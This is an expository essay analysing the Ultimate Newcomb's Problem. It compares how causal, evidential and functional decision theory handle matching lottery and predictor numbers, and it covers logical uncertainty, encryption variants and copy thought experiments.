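Suppose the lottery's number is composite. If she two-boxed, Omega's number would be composite too, and she would get $2,001,000. If she one-boxed, Omega's number would be prime, so it would no longer match the lottery's, and she would get $3,000,000. Suppose instead that the lottery's number is prime. If she one-boxed, she would get $1,000,000. If she two-boxed, Omega's number would be composite, so the numbers would again differ, and she would get $1,000.

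| What the FDT agent imagines | Lottery's number is composite | Lottery's number is prime |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $3,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Two-boxing | $2,001,000 | $1,000 |

One-boxing is better by $999,000 in both columns, so she doesn't need to know how likely the lottery's number is to be composite. This is a dominance argument, like the CDT agent's, but it reaches the opposite conclusion.

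The two arguments differ only in the two cases where Omega has made an error. A CDT agent who keeps the match fixed assigns one-boxing $2,000,000 if the number is composite, and two-boxing $1,001,000 if it is prime. The FDT agent replaces both cases with ones in which Omega has predicted her correctly, which turns the $1,000 advantage of two-boxing into a $999,000 disadvantage. The EDT agent also regards the errors as unlikely, but she accounts for this by changing the probability that the shared number is composite, so in her calculation the lottery's number changes along with Omega's.

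Odd as it may seem, she bases her decision on cases in which the numbers differ, even though she can see that they match, because she is asking what would have been in the box if her reasoning had led to a different choice. The match is no guide to that, because changing one of the numbers would break it, just as the calculators in Paris and Tokyo, which happen to share a colour, would no longer do so if the colour of one were changed.

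Yudkowsky and Soares argue for treating the two sorts of connection differently without assuming FDT. They imagine offering a CDT agent two binding commitments. One takes effect before the prediction in Newcomb's problem and makes her one-box. The other takes effect before the cancer spreads in the smoking lesion problem and makes her give up smoking. She would accept the first, because it makes a full box much more likely, and refuse the second, because it wouldn't improve her health.

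The same test separates the two numbers here. If a player commits to one-boxing before Omega chooses its number, she causes Omega to choose a prime. But if she commits before the lottery draws to two-boxing whenever the numbers match, she does not change her chance of winning the lottery. The lottery number is like the lesion in that her commitment does not affect it, even on a day when it equals Omega's number.

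Some commenters in the 2013 thread used a simpler argument. One spent most of the two minutes confused, then noticed that neither Omega nor the player could affect the lottery, ignored it, and answered as in Newcomb's problem. The FDT agent's table supports this argument, since the lottery adds $2,000,000 to the composite column for both acts and nothing to the prime column.

Another argument for one-boxing depends on how Omega makes its predictions. Suppose Omega simulates the agent and shows the copy the lottery's number in both places. An agent who sees matching numbers might then be the copy, and one commenter recommended choosing as if she were the copy. If the lottery's number is composite and the copy one-boxes, Omega can't use that number, so it gives the real agent a prime instead and she gets $3,000,000. If the copy two-boxes, Omega can use the lottery's number, and the real agent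 gets $2,001,000. If the lottery's number is prime, the real agent gets $1,000,000 whatever the copy does, if she one-boxes whenever the numbers differ.

This gives even a CDT agent some reason to one-box, because the copy's choice causally determines Omega's number. But the argument works only if the agent can't tell the simulation from reality and the copy cares about the real agent's money. FDT needs neither assumption. An FDT agent who is sure she is real, facing an Omega who understands her well without simulating her, would still use the table above.

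### If Omega treats different agents differently

Soares's comparison assumes that m is 1, which isn't stated in the problem. He adds that the ranking is similar when Omega matches the numbers only some of the time, but leaves the proof as an exercise. In the comments on his restatement, one critic objected that m need not be the same for every agent, or even be above zero. Omega knows what sort of agent it faces and might, for example, never show a match to a CDT agent. She would then never be in the situation described, and the critic concluded that nobody could say how well CDT does in it.

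The formulas answer most of this. Give each policy its own m. The FDT agent's m affects which prime number Omega gives her on a prime day, and the CDT agent's m affects which composite number Omega gives her on a composite day. Neither affects how much money they make, so neither appears in their formulas. Only the EDT agent's m does, and the gaps between the policies are:

FDT minus EDT: $999,000 × pm

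EDT minus CDT: $999,000 × (1 − pm)

Since pm is a probability, neither gap can be negative, so the order is FDT, then EDT, then CDT for every value of m, whatever Omega does with the other two agents. If Omega matches only some composite numbers, m is the average rate at which it matches them.

Another commenter noticed that the ranking isn't always strict. If Omega never matches a composite number for the EDT agent, then m is 0 and she earns as much as the FDT agent. She never sees a match, so she never uses her rule for matches and the two agents behave identically. EDT ties with CDT only if m is 1 and the lottery always draws a composite number, which a real lottery wouldn't do.

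A defender of Soares's ranking conceded these ties but held that the missing details don't otherwise change the order. The defender is right about average earnings over all days. This doesn't give the critic the comparison they demanded, which covers only days when the two numbers match, but someone comparing policies isn't trying to make that comparison.

Varying m also shows how much Omega can reduce each policy's earnings. One commenter in the 2013 thread imagined a nice Omega, which never makes the numbers match, and a mean one, which makes them match whenever this saves it money. With p at 0.5, the EDT agent earns $2,000,000 per game from the nice Omega and $1,500,500 from the mean one. The mean Omega can't reduce the FDT agent's earnings, because it can make the numbers match only when she has already lost the lottery.

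### When a one-boxer sees a match

A one-boxer who sees a match is 99.9% sure that the number is prime, so she has almost certainly lost the lottery. She will probably leave with $1,000,000, having declined the visible $1,000. Two-boxers who see a match usually leave with $2,001,000. Any case for one-boxing has to accept this difference, as its defenders did in the 2013 thread.

They answer that the match is bad news, but one-boxing didn't cause the lottery to draw a prime number. It would have drawn the same number if she had been someone who two-boxes on a match. Omega would then have put a different prime in the box, and she would have one-boxed and left with the same $1,000,000. The two-boxer who leaves with $2,001,000 had a luckier lottery draw, and a one-boxer would have left with $3,000,000 on that draw.

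One commenter admitted to still wanting the $1,000 in box A. Knowing that the number was prime, this commenter would have liked to get away with taking both boxes, but expected to fail because they had already settled on one-boxing. An agent who could reliably get away with it would two-box when the numbers match, and Omega wouldn't have shown such an agent a matching prime.

The commenter wedrifid defended leaving the $1,000 in box A with a harsher version of Newcomb's problem. Both boxes are transparent, and Omega fills box B in the usual way 99.99% of the time but does the reverse in the remaining 0.01%. Even on finding box B empty, wedrifid would leave the $1,000 and go home with nothing. Someone who one-boxes whatever she sees earns an average of $999,900 in this problem, while someone who always two-boxes earns $1,100. wedrifid attributes the rare loss to chance and sees no reason to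 give it extra weight just because the thought experiment describes that case instead of one of the other 9,999. Someone who accepts this should find it easier to one-box in the Ultimate Newcomb's Problem, where the unlucky one-boxer still gets a million dollars.

The surprise hanging paradox illustrates the trade. A judge tells a prisoner that he will hang on one of the next five weekdays and that the day will surprise him. If the judge would never hang anyone on a Friday, because by then it wouldn't be a surprise, the prisoner can rule out Friday, then Thursday, and so on back to Monday. One commenter suggested that the judge roll a five-sided die and stick to the result, even if it is Friday. The judge would then accept a one-in-five chance of an unsurprising hanging so that a hanging on any of the other four days would be a surprise.

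In the same way, the one-boxer can't tell a prime match from a composite one, so she can't refuse the $1,000 only when refusing it pays. Her willingness to leave it behind on any match stops Omega from matching the lottery's number when that number is composite, which is worth $999,000 to her each time Omega would otherwise have matched it.

The case for taking only box B rests on judging a choice by how well agents who make it do on average. Yudkowsky and Soares apply this standard throughout their paper. Schwarz does not accept it, and holds that two-boxing is the rational choice in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, even though one-boxers usually leave richer there too.

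## Whether the problem says enough to condition on the match

Most one-boxers and two-boxers agree that an EDT agent who sees matching numbers will take both boxes, though they disagree about what the agent should do. A commenter on *Nate Soares on the Ultimate Newcomb's Problem* disputed this. The commenter argued that an EDT agent takes the action with the highest total of P(outcomes | action) × U(outcomes, action), and that the problem doesn't give those probabilities because Soares never explains how Omega decides whether to make the numbers equal. EDT's recommendation would then be undetermined. The commenter also found it suspicious to have the agent condition on the numbers being equal, since their equality is "part of the outcomes".

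This objection conflates two complaints, one about where the match belongs in EDT's formula and one about missing probabilities. The second is harder to dismiss.

### Observation or outcome

The commenter's formula has no place for observations. The version that Yudkowsky and Soares use does, namely the x in P(o | a, x).

If the match belongs in x, the agent discards every outcome in which the numbers differ before she compares the acts. The shared number is then either prime or composite, and two-boxing is strong evidence that it is composite. This gives the two-boxer's figures of $2,000,000 for two-boxing and $1,001,000 for one-boxing.

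Now suppose the match is one feature of the outcomes she still has to weigh. She must then also consider games in which the numbers differ, and it is natural to compare policies. If Omega never errs, the probabilities are as follows, where p is again the chance of a composite lottery number and m is the chance that Omega makes the numbers match when it can do so without erring.

| Outcome | Payment | Always one-box | Two-box only on a match |
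|---|---|---|---|
| Match, prime | $1,000,000 | (1 − p)m | 0 |
| No match, lottery's number prime | $1,000,000 | (1 − p)(1 − m) | 1 − p |
| Match, composite | $2,001,000 | 0 | pm |
| No match, lottery's number composite | $3,000,000 | p | p(1 − m) |

Switching from the first policy to the second moves some probability from the $3,000,000 outcome to the $2,001,000 outcome without improving any other outcome. On this reading, two-boxing on a match is a mistake, as the one-boxers say.

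A lot depends on which reading is right, and the problem's wording favours the first, because the agent is already looking at the screen. Before it lit up, she could have treated the match as one possibility among others, but doing so now would mean ignoring something she has seen, which an evidentialist won't do. The commenter's formula suits an agent who decides before she looks. That may be the better time to judge a choice, but EDT tells an agent who has already looked to condition on what she saw.

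### What the accuracy figure settles

The other complaint is that the agent can't learn anything from the match without knowing how matches come about. A positive result from a medical test means little to someone who doesn't know how often healthy people test positive, and a match is similar. When a two-boxer sees one, either Omega has correctly matched a composite number or it has mistakenly matched a prime. Let e be the probability that Omega matches the lottery's number when a match would make its prediction wrong. For a two-boxer who sees a match, the odds are:

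composite : prime = p × m : (1 − p) × e

Soares's version gives neither m nor e.

The reply in defence of Soares's analysis was that this doesn't matter, because EDT would give the same answer whatever mechanism fills the gap. Another comment on the same side was that, although the problem isn't fully specified, anyone who objects should point to a specific missing detail that affects the decision.

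There is such a detail in Soares's version, whose wording does not rule out the following Omega. Suppose the lottery draws primes and composites equally often. Omega matches the lottery's number in one of every 1,500 games in which a match would be a correct prediction, and a fault makes it match in one of every 1,000 games in which a match would be a wrong one. This Omega is right in more than 99.9% of all games. But wrong matches outnumber right ones by three to two, so its accuracy when the numbers match is only 40%, for one-boxers and two-boxers alike. Given a match, one-boxing is worth $1,600,000 and two-boxing $1,401,000, so an EDT agent takes one box.

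Yudkowsky's wording says enough to condition on the match, because he stipulates that Omega is also right in 99.9% of the cases where the numbers match. He doesn't give separate figures for one-boxers and two-boxers. Heighn, answering a question about the accuracy figure in *Newcomb's Lottery Problem*, suggested reading it as the probability that Omega predicted your choice, whichever choice you make. Applied here, that reading would set both a1 and a2, the accuracies for one-boxers and two-boxers who see a match, to 0.999.

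The agent doesn't need such a generous reading, though. Let f be the probability that she two-boxes given a match. Yudkowsky's average then requires:

(1 − f) × a1 + f × a2 = 0.999

An EDT agent two-boxes if a1 + a2 is greater than 0.999. Subtracting the average from that sum leaves:

a1 + a2 − 0.999 = f × a1 + (1 − f) × a2

If f is strictly between 0 and 1, the right-hand side can't be negative. It could be zero only if a1 and a2 were both zero, in which case Omega would always be wrong. So a1 + a2 is greater than 0.999 and EDT favours two-boxing, no matter how Omega produces the matches. The reply to the objection is correct for Yudkowsky's problem.

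The proof doesn't show that EDT favours two-boxing by much. The advantage of two-boxing in dollars is the right-hand side multiplied by $1 million. The table shows the smallest advantage compatible with the 99.9% average for several values of f.

| f | a1 | a2 | Advantage of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.999 | $999,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.9 | $901,000 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0 | $1,000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.9991 | 0 | about $100 |

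The last two rows describe an agent who hardly ever two-boxes on a match and does so only through a slip that Omega never foresees. When she two-boxes, the number is prime, so two-boxing is no longer good news about the lottery. She prefers it only for the $1,000 in box A, or what is left of it. (The advantage shrinks in the same way for an agent who is almost certain to two-box, if Omega never foresees her one-boxing.)

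The proof also depends on two of Yudkowsky's figures coinciding. The $1,000 in box A is 0.1% of $1 million, and Omega's error rate is also 0.1%. Suppose Omega were right about 99% of matches, the accuracy Heighn uses for the variant. An agent who two-boxes once in 1,000 matches, always by an unforeseen slip, would have an a1 of about 0.991 and an a2 of 0. One-boxing would be worth about $1,009,000 and two-boxing $1,001,000, so EDT would favour one box. At 99% accuracy, then, the mechanism can change the answer, unless one adopts Heighn's reading.

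Yudkowsky and Soares use unforeseen slips of this kind to argue against EDT. In their Cosmic Ray Problem, an agent can take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and she then has to pay $1,000 for a medical check-up. If she almost always takes the $1, taking the $100 is a sign that a ray has hit her. According to EDT, she should therefore take the $1. Her fear of taking the $100 is justified, because she takes it only when she has to pay for the check-up.

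The proof doesn't apply at the extremes. If the agent is certain that she will one-box, f is 0 and a2 is undefined. Yudkowsky and Soares's version of EDT leaves out any act with probability zero, so she one-boxes by default, whatever the prizes. They credit the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn with noticing in 1977 that an EDT agent whose prior probabilities are extreme enough can be made to do anything.

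Conditioning on a match is also impossible if matches have probability zero, as they would if Omega always avoided them. But an agent who sees a match knows that Omega doesn't always avoid them. She also can't suppose that Omega tries to avoid matches and failed this once, because if matches happened only when Omega was wrong about her, its accuracy on them would be zero, not 99.9%.

### Can Omega be that accurate?

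The agent can't use the accuracy figure if no predictor could achieve it. Yudkowsky also stipulates that Omega chooses its number independently of the lottery number, and several readers of *The Ultimate Newcomb's Problem* doubted that Omega could do this and still be that accurate.

The two numbers can be independent if the agent always one-boxes, since Omega then gives her a random prime and ignores the lottery. But if she two-boxes only when the numbers match, as the EDT agent does, Omega has to avoid the lottery's number if it is prime and may use it if it is composite. The numbers can't be independent in that case, because Omega's options depend on the lottery draw.

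If Omega's number were completely independent of the lottery number, Omega would be wrong in almost every match. Suppose the lottery draws evenly from several thousand numbers and Omega ignores the result. The numbers almost always differ, so this agent, who two-boxes only when they match, almost always one-boxes. To be right in 99.9% of games, Omega therefore has to choose a prime about 99.9% of the time. The lottery is equally likely to match any number Omega picks, so about 99.9% of matches will be on primes. Omega will be wrong about all of those because she two-boxes, which leaves its accuracy on matches at about 0.1%.

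A lottery that drew almost nothing but composites could fix this, because most of the matches would then be on composites even though Omega seldom chose one. But an agent with the opposite policy, one-boxing only on a match, would need a lottery that drew almost nothing but primes. A commenter noticed this conflict and concluded that the scenario was "not a well formed problem". (The comment seems to pair each lottery with the wrong policy, but the conflict is real.) Richard, one of the two-boxers, had a similar doubt after drawing a causal diagram. His decision depended on the lottery's number and Omega's number depended on his decision, so he didn't see how the two numbers could be statistically independent.

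Another commenter proposed a repair that gives up a little independence. In this version, the lottery draws at random from a pool containing equal numbers of primes and hard-to-factor composites. Once the lottery's number is fixed, Omega works out what the agent would do on seeing each number in box B. It then picks at random from the primes on which she would one-box and the composites on which she would two-box.

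If each group contains N numbers, it is easy to count Omega's options against an agent who two-boxes only on a match:

- When the lottery's number is prime, Omega can use any of the other N − 1 primes.
- When the lottery's number is composite, Omega can use any of the N primes or the lottery's own number, which makes N + 1 options.

She therefore never sees a matching prime, and when the lottery draws a composite, she sees a match in one of every N + 1 games. If N is 1,500, that is about one game in 3,000 overall, which fits the few thousand games that Yudkowsky's agent has already played.

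The commenter thought this independent enough for the spirit of the problem, and over all games it is. Omega puts a prime in box B whenever the lottery draws a prime, and 99.93% of the time when the lottery draws a composite, a difference nobody would notice in a few thousand games. But when the numbers match, the dependence is complete, because every match is on a composite. An EDT agent who knew Omega worked like this would have all the probabilities she needed, and she would two-box.

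Others questioned whether Omega's task made sense. One commenter tried to write the problem as a computer program and couldn't get it to work. To predict the agent, Omega has to supply everything she will see, including the number in box B, which Omega is still trying to choose. Gary Drescher avoided this difficulty in his version of the transparent-box problem by specifying that the prediction is about what the agent does if she sees both boxes full. Yudkowsky doesn't specify which number Omega imagines the agent seeing.

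Omega can solve this by looking for a number that makes its prediction come true, as in the repair above. Without the lottery, it will find one unless the agent's policy is to two-box on every prime and one-box on every composite. An agent who tried to defeat Omega by two-boxing on odd numbers and one-boxing on even ones would get an odd composite. To defeat it every time, she would have to recognise primes, and the trolley prevents that. The commenter who had tried to write the program accepted this and agreed that no policy could do better than always one-boxing, but still blamed this kind of ambiguity for many of the past failures to work out decision theory.

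One commenter on Heighn's post argued that Omega is impossible in principle, because predicting someone who reacts to the predictor's own action runs into the halting problem. That is the problem of telling whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, and no general method can solve it. Another commenter replied that a predictor of human beings may not need a general method. This reply is stronger for Yudkowsky's agent, because she has only two minutes to think and a sufficiently fast Omega could follow her reasoning to the end.

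### Being unsure whether 1033 is prime

Since 1033 is prime, an agent who sees it and two-boxes has met one of Omega's errors. One two-boxer in the 2013 thread worked this out and reported the result in a simple cipher, concluding that two-boxing had left "a mere thousand dollars". (It had in fact left $1,001,000.)

If both numbers are 1033, Omega is right about every one-boxer and wrong about every two-boxer. The 99.9% is an average over matches on many different numbers, and the agent can apply it to 1033 only because she can't tell whether 1033 is prime or composite. This kind of uncertainty is common in ordinary life, but standard probability theory doesn't allow for it.

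Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, use the digits of π to explain why. Suppose the 87,653rd digit is a 7. That is a mathematical truth, so it follows from any other truth, such as 1 + 1 = 2. The laws of probability make a statement at least as probable as anything that implies it. A perfectly consistent reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2, even if she has never calculated it. *Logical Induction* (2016) traces the difficulty back at least to I. J. Good in 1950.

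By the same rule, the probability that 1033 is composite is zero, whatever the agent does. If she obeyed the rule, her choice would give her no evidence about the number. She would expect $1,000,000 from one-boxing and $1,001,000 from two-boxing, so she would still take both boxes under EDT. The same would happen if both numbers were 7, as one commenter suggested. The arithmetical uncertainty therefore doesn't determine what the EDT agent does in this problem, but it accounts for most of the difference in value between her options, which would fall from $999,000 to $1,000 without it.

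How confident should an agent be that 1033 is composite if she hasn't checked? Garrabrant and colleagues list a number of things that people have wanted from good reasoning about unproved claims. One is that a reasoner with nothing better to go on should use the rate at which similar claims are true. She should give a probability of about 10% to a 7 in some distant place in π. For numbers near 1033, the usual estimate of the proportion of primes is 1 divided by the natural logarithm of 1033, or about 14%. (A commenter in the 2013 thread got 33% from the same formula by using logarithms to base 10.)

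A match combines with the agent's earlier estimate rather than replacing it, although the commenter found the match suspicious and was inclined to discard the estimate. If the lottery drew only primes, for example, p would be zero in the odds given earlier, and the odds of a composite number would still be zero after a match. The stipulated 99.9% describes matches after the two have been combined. For a two-boxer who sees a match, "similar claims" are about numbers that other two-boxers saw on both the screen and the box, not numbers near 1033 in general. If Omega is as accurate about two-boxers as it is on average, 99.9% of those numbers were composite.

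None of this is a theory of how to assign such probabilities consistently, but Garrabrant and colleagues offer a partial one, called logical induction. They treat each mathematical statement as a share that will be worth $1 if true and nothing if false. The reasoner's probability for the statement is the price at which she will buy or sell the share, and her prices change daily as she proves more theorems. Very roughly, no trader using a reasonably fast computer program should be able to make unlimited profits from her prices without risking unlimited losses. An older standard required that no combination of bets at her prices could guarantee her a loss. That was too strict, because anyone who knew a mathematical fact she didn't could have arranged such bets.

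On this approach, the agent can give "1033 is composite" a price between $0 and $1 until she has worked it out. But the guarantees that Garrabrant and colleagues prove are mostly about how prices behave in the long run, so they don't determine what price someone with two minutes and no calculator should set. A group of earlier proposals relaxed the rules of probability for limited reasoners, but *How to apply Rates of Incoherence to Uncertainty about Logic and Mathematics* (2019), a presentation, objects that none of them included a decision theory to show the reasoner how to use the probabilities.

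### Encrypting the numbers

The Ultimate Newcomb's Problem doesn't have to involve mathematical uncertainty. In the 2013 thread, a commenter complained that the problem treats people unfairly, because two players who each take both boxes can get different rewards if only one of them has tried to factor the number. Someone suggested encrypting the numbers with a key that only Omega and the lottery's operators know.

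Suppose the encryption always turns the same number into the same string of symbols. The agent then sees two identical strings, so she knows that the numbers match, but she doesn't know what the number is and couldn't work it out in her head. She lacks an ordinary fact about the world, like the contents of a sealed envelope. Standard probability theory handles this easily, and she can be certain of every truth of arithmetic while remaining unsure whether the hidden number is prime.

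EDT's calculation and the one-boxer's argument about average earnings stay the same. It is much less tempting to describe the two-boxer as trying to control arithmetic, since nobody can point to a particular number that she hopes to make composite. She also can't follow policies such as two-boxing on numbers that end in 3, because she can't read the last digit and can usefully check only whether the strings are the same.

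But encryption doesn't restore full independence. If an agent two-boxes when the strings match, an accurate Omega can't match a prime, so Omega still has to take the lottery's number into account.

### FDT and its own output

An FDT agent also faces a mathematical difficulty. She compares her options by supposing different outputs from her decision procedure, but the procedure's output for a given input is logically determined. If it produces one-boxing, then "it produces two-boxing" is false in the same way as "6288 + 1048 = 3159". Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, and call the lack of a satisfactory account of such suppositions the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT.

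They considered having the agent ask what would happen if she used a different procedure, but this doesn't avoid the impossible supposition, because Omega has predicted the procedure she actually uses. For the prediction to agree with her choice, she would have to imagine Omega treating her actual procedure as if it behaved like the other one, which requires the same impossible supposition.

They argue in defence that people manage this kind of reasoning reasonably well: mathematicians discuss what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were true and what would follow if it were false, although one of those assumptions is probably contradictory. They concede in a footnote, however, that nobody yet has a formal definition of conditional probability that works for false logical statements. Their version of FDT therefore requires someone to supply a diagram of what depends on the procedure's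 output, and this diagram is easy to draw for the Ultimate Newcomb's Problem.

An EDT agent has some of the same difficulty. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues point out in *Inductive Coherence* (2016) that a fully consistent set of probabilities must give probability one to the actual output of any computation that finishes. These computations include a test of whether 1033 is prime and, if the agent knows exactly what program she runs and what she has observed, her own reasoning. She would then be certain of her choice before making it, f would be 0 or 1, and EDT could no longer compare the two acts. To use EDT, she has to be unsure what her reasoning will produce, or allow for a physical accident that could make her do something else.

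EDT still requires less than FDT. An EDT agent only needs to be uncertain about her choice, whereas an FDT agent has to say what else would be different if a false mathematical statement were true. If the two numbers are encrypted, primality is no longer one of the EDT agent's unsolved mathematical questions. The FDT agent's difficulty remains, because the output of her procedure is a mathematical fact whether or not she can read the number in the box.

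## How two numbers come to be equal: prediction, copying, selection and chance

In Newcomb's problem, the agent's choice is evidence about box B before she has observed anything, because her way of deciding leads to both her choice and Omega's prediction. In the Ultimate Newcomb's Problem, her choice is evidence about Omega's number for the same reason. It becomes evidence about the lottery's number only when she learns that the two numbers are equal. Whether that evidence matters depends on what made them equal.

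### Common causes and common effects

If an arrow means "influences", Newcomb's problem looks like this:

choice ← way of deciding → Omega's prediction → contents of box B

The agent's way of deciding is a common cause of her choice and of what is in the box. The Ultimate Newcomb's Problem has a longer diagram:

choice ← way of deciding → Omega's number → match ← lottery's number

The match is a common effect of the two numbers, meaning that it depends on both. If Omega takes the lottery's number into account, the causal diagram also has an arrow from the lottery's number to Omega's. No arrow leads from the agent to the lottery's number.

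New information has opposite effects in the two structures. Learning about a common cause can remove a correlation. The philosopher Ellery Eells used this to argue that an EDT agent should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) explains that, in his argument, whatever causes the agent's choice must work through her beliefs and desires. If she knows them, she already has all the evidence about the box that her choice could give her, so she may as well take the extra $1,000. On Eells's view, her choice after a match wouldn't be evidence about the lottery's number either. She would still two-box, but only for the $1,000. Richard's point about the gum puzzle is a reason to doubt that his argument works against Omega, which predicts reasoning that she hasn't finished yet.

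Learning about a common effect can create a correlation between its causes. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) gives the example of a university where both ability and parental wealth help an applicant get in. Even if the two are unrelated among applicants, they are correlated among admitted students, so learning that a student is not very able makes it more likely that her parents are rich. This happens because most applicants with neither advantage were rejected, not because ability affects parental wealth.

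A match does the same to the agent's choice and the lottery's number. Suppose the lottery draws evenly from 1,500 primes and 1,500 composites, and Omega picks from the same pool without regard to the lottery. Three million one-boxers and three million two-boxers each play once, and they choose without looking at the lottery's screen. Omega is right about 99.9% of each group. On average, the results are:

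| | Games in which the lottery draws a composite | Matches | Matches on a composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 1,500,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Two-boxers | 1,500,000 | 1,000 | 999 |

The two groups win the lottery equally often overall. But among players with matching numbers, 999 of the 1,000 two-boxers have won it, compared with one of the 1,000 one-boxers. The evidentialist's 99.9% is correct for the 1,000 games in which two-boxers have matching numbers, while 50% is correct for all three million games. The figures differ because the 99.9% leaves out the 2,999,000 games in which the numbers differed.

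### Removing the observation

This suggests that we can tell the two structures apart by checking whether the agent's choice still predicts the other number when we don't condition on the numbers being equal.

To remove the observation properly, the lottery's screen has to be covered until the agent has chosen. Hiding it only from an onlooker is not enough. Suppose an EDT agent can see the screen and two-boxes only when the numbers match. An onlooker who hears that she took both boxes can infer that the numbers matched, and therefore that the lottery's number was almost certainly composite. Her choice predicts the lottery's number for this onlooker only because she responded to the match.

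With the screen covered, her choice gives her no evidence about the lottery, so the lottery adds $2,000,000p to the value of each act. The rest is Newcomb's problem, so the EDT agent one-boxes. In Newcomb's problem itself, her choice is evidence about what is in the box without any observation like seeing the screen.

An evidentialist can accept all of this and still two-box when the screen is uncovered. The test shows where a correlation comes from, and a correlation that comes from a common effect is still good evidence. A student at the university, for example, would be right to use such a correlation to make guesses about her classmates' parents.

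But the evidence does not show what would have happened if she had chosen differently. *Taming Entanglement* (2025), a paper on the philosophy of quantum mechanics, illustrates this with Death in Damascus, a puzzle in which a traveller must choose between two cities and Death will be in one of them. Suppose that the traveller and Death choose separately, and that a researcher interviews only the travellers who survived. All of them went to the city where Death wasn't, so they seem to have a talent for avoiding him. A survivor who went to Aleppo can be certain that Death went to Damascus. But if he had gone to Damascus instead, he would have met Death there and would not have been interviewed.

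*W as the Edge of a Wedge* (2024) calls a correlation of this kind "counterfactually fragile", meaning that it would not have held if things had gone differently. A commenter on *Nate Soares on the Ultimate Newcomb's Problem* similarly objected that a two-boxer there was treating the equality of the two numbers as "robust", when a different choice would have broken it.

An FDT agent won't act on a correlation just because it passes the test. In the smoking lesion problem, smoking predicts cancer without anyone observing a match, but an FDT agent still smokes because the correlation doesn't come from her decision procedure. The test detects a different mistake, which can arise even when no lesion is involved.

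### Copies in distant rooms

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a case where two things are bound to be equal. You are a deterministic computer program, and a perfect copy of you is in a simulated room light years away. Both rooms contain a whiteboard and markers, and you and your copy receive identical inputs. Whatever you write on your whiteboard will also appear on the other one. If someone offered you $10 million to make the two whiteboards differ, you would fail, however whimsical you tried to be.

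Carlsmith then has you and your copy each choose between sending the other $1,000,000 and keeping $1,000. You care only about your own money. Your choice can't affect your copy's, so a CDT agent keeps the $1,000, and so does its copy. EDT and FDT agents send the million and receive a million from their copies. Carlsmith thinks keeping the $1,000 would be crazy, because the two outcomes in which the copies choose differently can't happen.

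The whiteboards pass the removal test. You would learn nothing from being told that they match, because they were going to match whatever you wrote, and you can already infer what is on the other one from what you write. Learning that Omega's number matches the lottery's does give you new information, and whether they match depends partly on what sort of agent you are.

One reader suggested flipping a coin to make the whiteboards differ. A simulated coin would land the same way in both rooms because the inputs are identical, so the randomness would have to come from outside the program. Carlsmith doesn't think the copies need to be perfect. Small copying errors, or a blue hat in one room and a red hat in the other, might stop you from controlling the exact words on the other whiteboard, but you and your copy would probably still make the same choice about the money.

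In notes on Carlsmith's case, Soares objects to saying that you control your copy, and argues that the decision procedure you share controls you both. For a simple choice like this one, the shared part can be much smaller than a whole mind. Two people who both work out that cooperating is better will make the same choice even if they would draw completely different pictures on a whiteboard. Soares understands prediction in the same way, since an accurate predictor has to work through the part of your reasoning that produces the choice. On this account, prediction and copying are similar because both reproduce that part of your reasoning, which a lottery doesn't do.

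### A partner and a coin

Equality needn't be certain in advance to pass the test. Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons, A or B. In one game, a partner who thinks much as she does is pressing a button in another room and makes the same choice 90% of the time, whichever button she presses. In the other, a fair coin has chosen A or B instead. In both games, she gets $100 if the partner or the coin chose A, and $1 for pressing B herself.

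There is also a referee who can forecast her choice. Before she presses a button, the referee may tell her that her choice and the other one will be the same. The referee says this only when it will turn out to be true, and otherwise stays silent. EDT gives the buttons these values if there is no referee, and after the referee has spoken:

| | Value of pressing A | Value of pressing B |
|---|---|---|
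| Partner, no referee | $90 | $11 |
| Coin, no referee | $50 | $51 |
| Partner, after hearing "same" | $100 | $1 |
| Coin, after hearing "same" | $100 | $1 |

Without the referee, an EDT agent presses A with the partner and B with the coin. Hearing the referee say "same" raises the probability of agreement to 1 in both games, so she presses A in both. The partner already agreed with her 90% of the time, so the remark only removes the remaining doubt. With the coin, all of the correlation comes from the remark. EDT's formula contains only the final probabilities, so after the remark it gives the same answer in both games.

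An FDT agent presses A with the partner, because they reason alike, and B with the coin. Suppose the EDT agent, playing with the coin, presses A whenever the referee says "same" and B when the referee is silent. If the coin came up B, the referee can't truthfully say "same" to her, so the referee stays silent and she gets $1. If the coin came up A and the referee says "same", she gets $100. Someone who always presses B gets $1 when the coin comes up B and $101 when it comes up A. The EDT agent therefore gets $1 less every time the referee says "same", and her pressing A doesn't make the coin come up A more often.

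### A second predictor

In a variant that doesn't come from the literature, a second predictor replaces the lottery. It picks its number by Omega's rule but pays what the lottery paid. Today the two predictors happen to have picked the same number.

If both predictors are right, a two-boxer gets $2,001,000 and a one-boxer gets $1,000,000. An EDT agent two-boxes, and now so does an FDT agent. When she imagines choosing differently, she lets both numbers change, since both depend on her decision procedure. (A CDT agent two-boxes too, for the usual $1,000.)

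The match makes no difference to the choice. Cover the second predictor's screen, and suppose each predictor is right 99.9% of the time about one-boxers and about two-boxers:

One-boxing: 0.999 × $1,000,000 + 0.001 × $2,000,000 = $1,001,000

Two-boxing: $1,000 + 0.001 × $1,000,000 + 0.999 × $2,000,000 = $2,000,000

An EDT agent calculates these same values after a match in Yudkowsky's problem. There she gets them by conditioning on the match, while here they are what each choice earns on average over all games, with or without a match. An FDT agent could fairly say that the EDT agent's calculation is right for this problem but not for Yudkowsky's.

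Uncovering the screen makes both agents a little more confident. Suppose the predictors make their errors independently, and two primes are as likely to match as two composites. When a two-boxer sees a match, the predictors were either both right about her or both wrong, with odds of 0.999² to 0.001², or about a million to one, in favor of both being right. Two-boxing is then worth about a dollar less than $2,001,000. The match is evidence that both predictors were right because each number depends on a separate prediction of her choice. A match with a lottery number would not provide this evidence, since the lottery doesn't predict her choice.

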